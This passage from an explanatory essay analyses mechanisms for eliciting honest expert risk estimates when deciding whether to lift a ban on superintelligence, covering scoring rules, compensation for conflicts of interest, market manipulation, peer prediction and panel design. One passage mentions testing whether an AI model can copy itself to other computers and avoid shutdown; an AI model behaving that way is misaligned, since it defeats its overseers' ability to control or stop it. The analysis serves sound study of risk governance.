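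There are several proposals for avoiding the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests that experts instead forecast a proxy, which is related to the outcome of interest but can be scored without randomising the decision. One candidate would be the result of a safety test that will take place whether or not the ban ends, though experts could still disagree about what it implied for lasting safety. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes forecasters compete, so that one gains what another loses. In a simple simulated environment, AI models trained this way did not learn to steer outcomes with their predictions, even where steering would have benefited them. But if the ban stays, nobody learns which of two competing forecasts of life without it was better. Only peer-based scoring, which compares the experts' answers with one another, needs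 no outcome.

An alternative from Chen and colleagues suits a ban better in that it requires no lottery and no payment after a catastrophe. The decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend an action instead of a probability, and pays her in proportion to how well things turn out for him. Suppose the law allows the ban to be lifted if the risk of catastrophe is at most 5 percent. The government could promise its adviser $95,000 if the ban stays, $100,000 if it ends and the world survives, and nothing after a catastrophe. If she believes the risk is 8 percent, she expects $92,000 from lifting the ban and recommends keeping it. If she believes it is 2 percent, she expects $98,000 and recommends lifting it.

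It would reveal only whether her estimate is above or below 5 percent, and the $100,000 would have to wait until survival was reasonably clear, so interest rates would matter again. More seriously, the payments would work only if they were the main thing she cared about. An expert who might die in the catastrophe has far more than $95,000 to lose if the ban is lifted, and one with shares in an AI company may have far more than $5,000 to gain.

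### Paying experts to ignore their own interests

Boutilier studied the simplest form of this problem. In his example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and she asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to predict rain. An ordinary scoring rule would reward him for accuracy, but the benefit to his relative could outweigh that reward.

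Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which subtracts the expert's outside interest from the payment:

payment = proper score − what the expert gains from the decision.

The payment is a proper score minus the expert's gain, so the payment and the gain add up to the proper score. She therefore does best to report what she believes. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty her best policy has this form.

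Suppose an expert owns shares that will gain $1 million if the ban ends, and the ban ends if she puts the risk below 5 percent. She believes the risk is 8 percent. Under a Brier score with a full prize of $1,000, answering 4.9 percent would cost her about $1 and earn her $1 million. To offset that gain, the organisers must make her payment $1 million higher if the ban stays than if it ends. They can pay her $1 million if it stays, charge her $1 million if it ends, or combine the two.

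Charging an expert costs the organisers less than paying her, but she may then refuse to take part. Boutilier shows that to make an expert at least as well off taking part as staying away, the organisers must be prepared to pay her as much as the largest difference between her gains from any two decisions. He advises decision-makers to consult experts who have little stake in the decision, who share their interests, or whom they can require to answer. An expert who wants the ban lifted whenever the risk is below 5 percent, and kept otherwise, needs no compensation.

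In a survey of many people, the sums are smaller because one false answer rarely changes the decision. If the shareholder has a 0.5 percent chance of being pivotal, she can expect a false answer to bring her

0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000.

An honest answer therefore has to earn her only about $5,000 more than a false one. The organisers could do this by paying her the full $1 million only when the ban stayed and a lower answer from her would have ended it. For 100 such experts, the expected cost would be $500,000. The actual bill could be much higher, because in a close survey many experts could each have changed the result. If the survey used the mean and the result were 5.01 percent, every expert who had written 2 percent or more could have ended the ban by writing 0, and the organisers would owe each of them $1 million.

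A larger Brier prize could also outweigh $5,000, but it is less effective at deterring experts from denying a small risk than from exaggerating it. An expert who believes 8 percent and writes 0 loses only 0.64 percent of the full prize, so the prize would have to exceed $780,000 to deter her. If a colleague who also believed 8 percent but wanted to keep the ban had the same $5,000 to gain by writing 100, a prize of about $5,900 would be enough.

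The 0.5 percent is also a matter of opinion. The payment needed depends on the influence experts think they have, so a shareholder who believes she has a 5 percent chance of being pivotal will need $50,000.

A legislature seems unlikely to approve such payments. The largest sums would go to the people with the greatest conflicts of interest, and an expert who expected full compensation could buy shares before the survey at little risk. Boutilier's model also assumes that everyone eventually observes the outcome whatever the decision, as with the weather. The part of the payment that cancels a financial interest doesn't depend on this assumption, because the organisers can see straight away whether the ban has ended. But cancelling the interest only makes the expert indifferent between honest and false answers. Giving her a reason to be honest still takes a proper score, which can't be calculated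 unless the outcome is observed.

### Interests that nobody can price

To use a compensation rule, the organisers need to know what each expert gains from each decision. They can estimate the value of her shareholdings, but a future job, a friendship or a reputation is much harder to value. Boutilier calculates that if the organisers know each of an expert's interests to within a range of width δ, she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. If they always use the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ.

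Suppose the organisers know that an expert's shares will gain between $800,000 and $1.2 million if the ban ends, and that she will earn up to $400,000 from extra inspection work if it stays. Both ranges are $400,000 wide. If the organisers guess too low for the shares and too high for the inspection work, the errors add up, and a false answer could be worth as much as $800,000 to her. Using the midpoint of each range reduces this maximum to $400,000, or $2,000 on average if her answer has a 0.5 percent chance of deciding whether the ban ends.

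A strictly proper score then limits how far she will go, because the penalty for a misreport increases with its size. With a full Brier prize of $100,000, she could profitably misreport by up to 14 percentage points to gain $2,000. Keeping her within one point would take a prize of $20 million. Boutilier argues that such misreports do limited damage, because they matter only if they push the result across the threshold, and close to the threshold the decision-maker has no strong preference either way. He therefore recommends making the penalties steepest there. His argument is persuasive for misreports of one point, but if experts can misreport by up to 14, one who believed the risk was 8 percent could write 0 or 22.

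The method doesn't work for moral interests, such as the hope of saving lives or the fear of extinction. No sum a government could pay would make up for them, and many people would find an offer of money insulting. The organisers also can't simply ask each expert how much the decision matters to them, because an expert who expected compensation would have a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier mentions preliminary results from work with Tuomas Sandholm, which suggest that no scheme can generally elicit both an honest forecast and an honest account of the expert's interests if the decision-maker then does what is best for himself.

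A more recent analysis reaches a similarly discouraging result for groups. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that consults experts on the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some own property that the barriers would devalue, and others have ties to construction companies. The city knows only a limit on the size of their combined interests. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget can guarantee a decision free from manipulation, unless the city ignores the experts' beliefs altogether. In the worst case, the distortion is at least proportional to

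(total outside interests / budget) × sensitivity,

where sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to the experts' beliefs.

If the city's spending rises in proportion to the average estimate, it becomes less sensitive to each answer as the number of experts grows, so consulting more people reduces the distortion, provided their combined stake in the decision stays the same. If each additional expert on superintelligence has as much at stake as the others, the combined stake grows in proportion to the number of experts and the advantage disappears. A ban with a single threshold is also more vulnerable to distortion, because a tiny change in the average can reverse the whole decision. A law that relaxed the ban gradually as estimates fell would reduce the effect of each answer.

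Wüthrich and colleagues also designed a payment rule that comes close to the smallest possible distortion for certain gradual decisions. It concentrates the rewards for accuracy where the decision is most sensitive to the answers. In a simulation based on data about loans in Uganda, where lenders relied on people who recommended borrowers, the rule increased the lender's profits. Bribery is easier to deal with than personal interest. A company that wants to corrupt the experts has to outbid the payments for honesty, so bribery is unprofitable if the budget for those payments is large enough compared with what the company stands to gain. That budget would have to be very large if the company expects to earn billions from superintelligence.

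### Markets whose traders want a particular decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A price of 8 cents for a $1 contract suggests that traders put the probability at about 8 percent. If the price could determine whether a ban is lifted, some traders would be willing to lose money to move it. Politicians have bet on themselves, hoping to make their victory look more likely.

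Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulators may make the price more accurate. If a manipulator pushes the price of a contract worth 8 cents down to 4 cents, anyone who knows better can profit by buying it. In their model, one trader wants the price to be near a target that the others don't know. On average her target has no effect on the price, because the others allow for the direction in which they expect her to push. The less certain they are about her target, the more they can earn from good information, so they acquire more of it. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post that explains the argument more simply, compares manipulators to traders who buy and sell at random, whose losses attract informed traders to the market.

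The argument depends on the informed traders having enough money and a reasonable idea of how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price. The model assumes that budgets are unlimited and that everyone knows how strong this motive is. Laboratory results are mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in the forecasts that outsiders made from the market price, and those traders did try to manipulate it. *Rah Price Manipulators* maintains that laboratory and field evidence confirms that manipulators can't reduce accuracy. But in other laboratory markets, well-funded manipulators with a single aim made the price uninformative and misled the people who relied on it.

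The largest field test suggests that manipulation partly works. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) studied 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where traders compete mostly for reputation and for winnings that they can donate to charity. The researchers randomly assigned each market to have its price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5, or left alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly within the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and in those where another platform offered a probability for the same event.

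Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effect lasted because a small change looks plausible and other traders learn from the price. In an earlier experiment on racetrack betting by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect of large temporary bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. A market on superintelligence would be much more like Manifold than a racetrack, because the outcome would be years away and nobody would have an independent probability to compare with the price. A change of 5 points would be more than enough to move an estimate of 4.4 percent above a threshold of 5 percent.

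Hanson and Oprea's argument also assumes that traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, and here they often couldn't. Suppose the contracts pay out if the ban ends and catastrophe follows. The ban ends if the price is below 5 cents; otherwise the ban stays and the organisers cancel all trades. A trader who wants to keep the ban could bid the price up to 10 cents. If she succeeded, the organisers would return her money, so the manipulation would cost her nothing. Traders who knew the price was too high would profit only if they had enough money to push it back below 5 cents.

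A trader who wants to end the ban would have an even easier task. She could sell contracts at 2 cents until the price fell below the threshold, and she would lose the bet only in a catastrophe, when nobody could collect from her. Someone who believed the risk was 8 percent could buy those contracts for a quarter of their expected payout, but would have no reason to, because they would pay out only when money was useless.

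## Can honesty be rewarded when the truth is never observed?

Peer-based scoring pays experts according to how their answers relate to one another's, so it can be used even when the outcome is never observed. The difficulty is ensuring that experts earn more by answering honestly than by conforming.

Simply paying experts to agree with each other doesn't reward honesty. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an online seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if she is paid for agreeing with him, she will hide her complaint. An expert who finds evidence of danger when most of her colleagues have found none would have the same reason to keep quiet.

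### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues propose peer prediction, which treats each answer as a forecast of someone else's answer. An expert reports only what her own evidence indicates. The organisers work out what a person with that evidence should expect another expert to say, and score this forecast against the other expert's actual answer.

Their numerical example can be adapted to the ban. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each expert has an 85 percent chance of seeing reassuring evidence if superintelligence is safe and a 45 percent chance if it is dangerous. Everyone, including the organisers, knows these figures. An expert who sees reassuring evidence should then put the probability that a colleague will say "safe" at 71 percent, while one who sees worrying evidence should put it at 54 percent.

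If the organisers paid for agreement, the expert with worrying evidence would say "safe", because that is still the likelier answer. Under peer prediction, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that her own answer implied for her colleague's answer. If she honestly says "dangerous", she expects

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If she says "safe", the organisers use 71 and 29 percent instead, and she expects

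0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

Honesty is an equilibrium, because no expert gains by lying if the others are honest. The organisers can add a fixed sum to each expert's payment so that no expert ends up owing them money.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If all the experts always say "safe", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, much better than the honest average of −0.63. Everyone saying "dangerous" is also an equilibrium, but it scores lower than honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists this problem among the method's known weaknesses. Miller and colleagues suggest making respondents fund one another's payments, so that they can't all profit from colluding. But an expert who expects everyone else to say "safe" would still do best to say it too.

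The method also depends on the organisers' model of how the experts' answers are related. With these numbers, an expert earns more by saying "safe" only if she expects more than 63 percent of her colleagues to say it. Suppose a quarter of them always say "safe" for strategic reasons, and another quarter always say "dangerous", whatever their evidence. An expert with reassuring evidence then expects only 61 percent to say "safe", so she would earn more by saying "dangerous", even if she doesn't care about the ban.

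The organisers could correct their model if they knew the size of each camp. Miller and colleagues also suggest letting respondents report any beliefs that differ from the organisers', preferably before they see the evidence, but AI experts saw most of the evidence long ago.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method that doesn't require the organisers to know how experts' beliefs are related. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. The organisers then calculate the actual shares and the geometric mean of the predictions for each answer. A respondent's score is the sum of two parts:

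information score = ln(actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share for that answer)

prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share).

Suppose 30 percent of experts say "safe" and everyone predicted 20 percent. Those who said "safe" get an information score of ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Those who said "not safe" get ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A minority answer can score higher than a majority answer if it is more common than people predicted. Everyone also gets a prediction score of −0.03 for predicting 20 percent instead of 30. A perfect prediction would score 0, the maximum.

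A sincere respondent expects to gain because her own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. In the peer prediction example, experts with reassuring evidence expect 71 percent to say "safe", while those with worrying evidence expect 54 percent. An expert with reassuring evidence therefore expects the average prediction for "safe" to be too low, and one with worrying evidence expects the same for "dangerous". In a large survey with these numbers, an expert with worrying evidence expects an information score of about 0.15 if she is honest and −0.19 if she lies. For one with reassuring evidence, the figures are 0.04 and −0.34.

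The organisers don't need to know the 85 and 45 percent behind these calculations, but the experts must agree on them. Rival schools of AI researchers disagree about such things, including what a reassuring test result would look like if superintelligence were dangerous. Open debate can also remove the payment's incentive to be honest. If everyone already knows from public statements that 60 percent will say "safe" and 40 percent "not safe", the predictions will be right and both answers will score ln 1 = 0.

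A camp could also manipulate the predictions. Suppose the forty cautious experts all answer "not safe" but predict that only 10 percent will do so, while the other sixty correctly predict 40 percent. The geometric average of the predictions falls to 23 percent, and each "not safe" answer earns 0.55. The false prediction lowers each of the forty experts' scores by 0.31, leaving a net gain of 0.24. The other sixty score −0.16 each, and any of them could do better by switching to "not safe". A lone expert couldn't gain this way, because her false prediction would lower her score by more than it raised the score of her answer, but a campaign could easily coordinate a group by email.

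### Asking many questions instead of one

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes asking many similar, independent questions as the usual remedy for uninformative answers. In a simple version that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, two respondents each gain a point when they agree on the same question and lose one when their answers to two different questions match. If both always say "safe", the gains and losses cancel out. With the evidence in the peer prediction example, honest experts would agree on 62.5 percent of shared questions and give matching answers to different questions 54.5 percent of the time, so each would earn an average of 0.08 points per question.

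*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) examines how much data peer prediction needs. A survey on lifting the ban provides very little, because it has only one question about whether ending the ban would be safe. The organisers could add questions about individual safety tests, but an expert could answer all of those honestly and still misreport their view on the question that decides whether the ban is lifted.

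Respondents can also coordinate on something other than their evidence, such as a question's topic. If half the questions concern biological weapons, two experts could answer "dangerous" to all of those and "safe" to the rest. Their answers would always match on the same question and would match half the time on different questions. This earns 0.5 points, about six times as much as honest answers earn.

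Most of these methods also assume that respondents value every extra point equally. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that students who grade one another's work, for example, care more about their final letter grade than about the exact score. It proposes a stricter standard, under which honesty must give a respondent at least as good a chance as lying of exceeding any score she might aim for. That would help with experts who mainly want to finish near the top of a published ranking, but it doesn't address any stake they have in whether the ban is lifted.

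### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to research the question carefully and report what it finds, her best guess about its median is also her best guess about the truth.

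The argument for rewarding matching forecasts depends on each forecaster believing that someone else will do the research. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize if their numbers match. They could all write 0 without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, the other two must do it as well to match that person's answer. Some AI forecasters have good records on short-term questions, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and each camp would consider different people careful.

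When experts disagree openly, reciprocal scoring rewards the minority for hiding their views. Suppose the organisers randomly divide the hundred experts from the earlier example into two groups of fifty. About thirty in each group believe the risk is 2 percent and twenty believe it is 8, so the median honest answer in each group is 2. An expert who believes 8 then does best to write 2. If all forty do, the survey will report unanimous agreement on 2 percent, and the ban will end even if the law requires broad consensus, although forty experts put the risk above the 5 percent threshold.

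Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster also has a reason to leave out any evidence she thinks the other group doesn't have. They recommend large teams that share information. If each of fifty people has a 10 percent chance of finding a useful article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them miss it. Large teams wouldn't help with an unpublished safety test that only a company's staff could have seen.

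*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argued for using reciprocal scoring on extreme risks, where ordinary accuracy scores arrive too late. The Forecasting Research Institute then used it for long-run questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Reciprocal scoring evidently doesn't always produce false agreement, but the gap is also a sign that the two groups started from very different assumptions, and these methods lose their guarantees when that happens.

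### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that pays out without an outcome. Experts give their forecasts one at a time, and each can see all the earlier ones. After every forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else earns money by moving the forecast closer to the final one. If the previous forecast was *p*, an expert changes it to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, she scores

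*r* × ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

This solves a problem with the decision market, where an expert earned nothing for a warning that kept the ban in force, because the organisers can now pay her whether the ban ends or stays. Suppose again that the current forecast is 3 percent, the threshold is 5 percent, and an expert has evidence that the risk is 8 percent. If she expects the final forecast to average 8 percent, she expects to score 0.030 by reporting 8 percent and 0.021 by reporting 4.9 percent.

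The final forecaster's prediction stands in for the outcome because she has seen everyone else's forecasts and so knows more than any of them. Srinivasan and colleagues had to deal with two temptations. An expert may exaggerate to make the final forecast more confident if the final forecaster sees their report, or hedge towards the common starting belief if she doesn't. Both temptations weaken as the final forecaster has more independent evidence that the expert can't see.

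For evidence like that in the peer prediction example, the formula guarantees strict honesty once the final forecaster has 38 pieces of it. In a market of 100 experts, that would mean paying the last 38 a flat fee. The bound is cautious, so fewer might be enough. But the evidence has to be independent given the truth, and AI researchers share so many sources that they may not have 38 such pieces among them.

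If everyone repeats the previous forecast, each scores zero, which makes lazy agreement less attractive than under simpler methods. Experts can still gain by coordinating a change. If one expert lowers the forecast from 3 percent to 1 percent and everyone after her repeats 1 percent, she earns a small positive score and the final forecast appears to confirm her claim. An honest participant can also be misled, because under the theory she should treat every earlier forecast as sincere and draw conclusions from it.

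*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) regards the scheme as sequential peer prediction more than as a true market, since participants trade only with an automated market maker. It is sceptical of the simpler idea of running an ordinary market and settling it at its own closing price. In one case from 2019, researchers did this because the studies meant to settle the market took too long. The prices predicted 75 percent of the results correctly, but the traders had believed that real results would settle their bets. Traders who knew that the closing price would settle them could have created a bubble.

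A newer proposal, *Evidence Markets* (2026), lets participants submit evidence along with their forecasts, which could reveal unpublished test results. It warns that the guarantees of peer prediction don't carry over cleanly when the same people trade and verify one another's evidence. There are so few AI safety experts that they would probably have to do both.

### What experiments have found

The best direct evidence on honesty comes from questions that include invented items. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people whether they recognised items such as brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. Participants whose pay depended on their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when the researchers also gave them an incentive to exaggerate. Truth serum payments can evidently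 reduce lying even when there is a modest reward for it. But claiming to recognise an invented brand is a simple falsehood, and the participants had no opposing camps to join.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, also found that the method improved honesty. They used questions for which they knew how honest answers should be distributed overall, although they couldn't tell which individuals had lied.

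In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth serum in a survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists about their own questionable research practices. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. More admissions probably mean more honesty, but nobody could check the answers, and the respondents were reporting their own conduct rather than judging a risk.

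In 2014, Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in a repeated online game. Players who received peer prediction payments learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players who received no such payments told the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues call the experimental record limited and mixed, and note that results depend on details such as whether uninformative equilibria exist.

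The largest test of accuracy is the first study by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, that became known within a month. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. One competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another for $100 prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win $100 only by chance. The median score on the main measure of error (lower is better) was −0.53 for people scored on real outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel, and −0.34 for those without an accuracy incentive. A second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, slightly favoured scoring on real outcomes.

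Reciprocal scoring worked almost as well as ordinary scoring, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they had a reason to forecast accurately. In a survey about superintelligence, both groups would be guessing each other's answers. The participants also had nothing to gain from a particular forecast of the oil price.

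### When experts care about the ban

Even if the experts shared the same assumptions and nobody coordinated, an outside interest could easily outweigh the payment. In the self-resolving market, an expert who reported 4.9 percent instead of 8 would lose about 0.009 points, or about $90 if a point is worth $10,000. The shareholder from the earlier example, who expected to gain $5,000 from a false answer, would still profit from giving it.

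Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all payments until they outweigh any conflict of interest. But larger payments also make coordinated lying more profitable. In the truth serum example, the forty experts who manipulated the predictions earned 0.24 points each. At $100,000 a point, each would earn $24,000 for helping to distort the survey's result.

Peer-based scoring is also more vulnerable than ordinary scoring to other experts' strategic answers. An expert whose pay depends on her colleagues' answers instead of an outcome has to consider their motives, even if she has no stake in the decision. If she suspects that many of them will choose their answers to keep or lift the ban, she may earn more by matching their strategy than by reporting her evidence.

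### Honest answers can be wrong

Rewarding honest reports does not guarantee correct ones. In their second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately for two weeks in the summer of 2020, and each was scored against the other's medians. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

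The forecasters underestimated the pandemic's death toll. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their policy rankings matched some later research but not all of it. They considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single measure, while several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Reciprocal scoring also did not make everyone fully honest. Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15 percent on average.

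Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy have tried to identify the correct answer from people's honest answers. Their "surprisingly popular" method, published in 2017, chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people reject it. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who correctly say no expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more common than predicted. In their experiments the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

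The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that more people give than respondents predicted. It works when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't, and also knows what the majority will think. If 30 percent of experts said the ban could be lifted safely, and the experts had predicted 20 percent on average, the method would pick "safe" and the ban would end even though 70 percent of the experts objected.

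None of these methods can correct an error that all the experts share. If every AI company relied on the same flawed safety test, all hundred experts might sincerely put the risk at 2 percent and expect their colleagues to do the same. Their answers would match one another's forecasts perfectly, and they would collect the full payment.

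## Which survey designs leave the least to gain from a false answer?

Paying experts for honesty works badly when nobody will observe the outcome and the experts care about the decision. Organisers can also change the survey so that a false answer has less effect on the decision or worse consequences for the expert who gives it. Each change has a drawback, and most leave some reason to misreport.

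### Questions that resolve within a year or two

Organisers could ask about test results, incidents or technical milestones instead of catastrophe. For example, they could ask whether an outside evaluator will find by the end of 2028 that an AI model can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. If the ban leaves existing models available for testing, this question resolves whether or not the ban ends, so a proper scoring rule can reward accurate forecasts.

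Precise questions also make it harder for experts to slant their answers. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a handbook chapter on expert advice, warns that vague wording lets experts inflate or play down a risk to suit the policy they favour. It recommends asking them to estimate facts and leaving the decision to others.

Insurers learned a similar lesson from catastrophe bonds, which pay investors regularly for taking on the risk of a disaster. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes a five-year legal fight over what one such arrangement covered after a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. But no known test is as closely related to the safety of superintelligence as wind speed is to storm damage.

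In a 2023 study, later published in a peer-reviewed journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute estimated how much short-term questions could contribute. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Questions that resolve within a year or two would probably narrow it even less.

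Someone still has to judge what a test result implies about lasting safety. Suppose an expert gives superintelligence research a 60 percent chance of passing some agreed test by 2028. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 4 percent if it passes and 14 percent if it fails, which makes 8 percent overall. If she wants to keep the ban, she can report the 60 percent honestly, collect her prize for accuracy, and claim that the other two figures are 30 and 55 percent. Her overall estimate is then

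0.60 × 30 + 0.40 × 55 = 40 percent,

and the only number that the organisers can score is true.

Organisers could give more weight to experts whose short-term forecasts had been accurate. Building those track records would take years, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group that is right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. A patient expert could also gain influence through honest forecasts, then give a false answer to the question that decides the ban, which nobody can check.

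Experts with an outside interest in the outcome can still gain from a false forecast as long as the forecasts decide whether the ban ends. A law could avoid this by basing the decision on the test result itself instead of forecasts of it. But experts would then have to choose the test in advance, and both sides would have a reason to argue for one that suited them. Companies would also have a reason to train their models to pass it.

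### Yes-or-no answers and quadratic voting

If experts can answer only "safe" or "not safe", none of them can outweigh their colleagues by giving an extreme number such as 100. Like the median rule, this format removes the incentive to exaggerate, but an expert can still gain by giving a false answer. It also hides how worried each expert is.

Quadratic voting for surveys gives each respondent a fixed budget of points to spend on several issues. One vote on an issue takes one point, two votes take four and three take nine. Respondents can show how strongly they feel, but anyone who takes an extreme position on one issue has fewer points left for the others.

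Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2019), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response*, compared this method mathematically with ordinary scales that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In their model, a respondent dislikes misreporting but wants to influence policy. If −1 and 1 are the ends of the scale and *x* is her true position, her best answer on an ordinary scale is

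(1 + influence / honesty) × *x*,

or the end of the scale if the formula goes beyond it. "Influence" is how much she thinks her answer affects the decision, and "honesty" is how much she dislikes misreporting. If influence is three times as large as honesty, true positions of 0.3 and 0.5 both become 1, and the organisers can't tell them apart. Under quadratic voting, a tight enough budget makes her shrink both answers by the same factor, so they stay in the ratio of 3 to 5.

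This works because she has equal influence on both issues. In a survey about the ban, one question would matter far more than the rest. Suppose her position on that question is 0.3, her position on a question with no consequences is 0.5, and her budget is just large enough to report both truthfully. Under the same model, she reports 0.54 on the ban and 0.22 on the other issue. She would have answered 1 about the ban on an ordinary scale, so quadratic voting has reduced her exaggeration, but it has also distorted an answer she would otherwise have given honestly.

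The method can do harm when respondents are sincere, because the budget may prevent them from reporting their strong views. It also doesn't remove loyalty to a party or camp. Cavaillé and colleagues expect it to help if people are most sincere about the issues they care about most, and to make matters worse if those are the issues on which they follow their camp. The second case seems plausible for AI experts who have campaigned for or against a ban.

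There is little experimental evidence. David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned online respondents to quadratic voting or ordinary scales and reported early signs that quadratic voting gave a clearer picture of the people with the strongest preferences, but those answers couldn't change a law. Quadratic voting is also a poor way to collect probabilities, because votes measure how strongly people feel, while the decision to lift the ban depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. It might still help a panel decide which safety tests matter most.

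### Who gets to answer

If organisers draw a small panel at random from a list of qualified experts, the minister cannot choose the members and the experts keenest to respond cannot select themselves. Making the draw shortly before the survey also leaves companies and campaigners little time to lobby the members. A small panel is easier to pay well, to brief on confidential evidence and to check for conflicts of interest. However, someone still has to compile the list, and the dispute over who counts as an expert would become a dispute over whom to include.

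The majority on a small panel can also differ from the majority of all the experts by chance. In the example with 100 experts, 40 of them cautious, a random panel of nine has a 26 percent chance of having a cautious majority. With 31 members, the chance falls to about 9 percent.

A more serious problem is that each member of a small panel has more to gain from a false answer. On a panel of nine that decides by majority, if each of the other eight has a 60 percent chance of saying "safe", the ninth has a 23 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. A false "safe" is therefore worth about $230,000 on average to an expert whose shares would gain $1 million if the ban ended. A random panel thus works better if its members first have to sell such shares.

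Excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove the financial motive to answer falsely, but also some of the best evidence. People who build the most advanced systems know things that outsiders don't, and on drug advisory committees, members with industry ties tend to be more skilled. The *Panel Members* page of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI lists a research leader at Google DeepMind and the head of a Microsoft laboratory. Excluding insiders wouldn't guarantee good judgement either. According to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, credentials such as years of experience and peer recommendations typically don't predict how accurate experts are under uncertainty.

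A reasonable compromise would let company researchers present evidence and answer questions but not vote. They could still present evidence selectively, but the voting members could ask what they had left out. Disclosing financial interests is easier and lets everyone vote, but it doesn't make a false answer less profitable, and readers have to guess how much to discount each answer. Neither approach addresses the hope of cures or the fear of extinction, which experts can't get rid of the way they could sell shares.

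### Anonymous answers and published reasons

Anonymity protects people who hold unpopular views. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes reputational cascades, in which people privately disagree with an emerging consensus but keep quiet to protect their reputation or avoid hostility. A secret ballot could help both an AI company employee who thinks the technology is dangerous and a safety campaigner who has become less worried. It also makes bribery harder, because an employer or colleague can't check whether an expert voted as agreed.

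An anonymous expert never has to defend a careless or dishonest figure, and the public can't see whether her answer matches what she says elsewhere. Anonymity also doesn't change her stake in the ban. The organisers could keep a confidential record of names to prevent duplicate answers and score any forecasts that resolve, but experts would have to trust them not to leak it.

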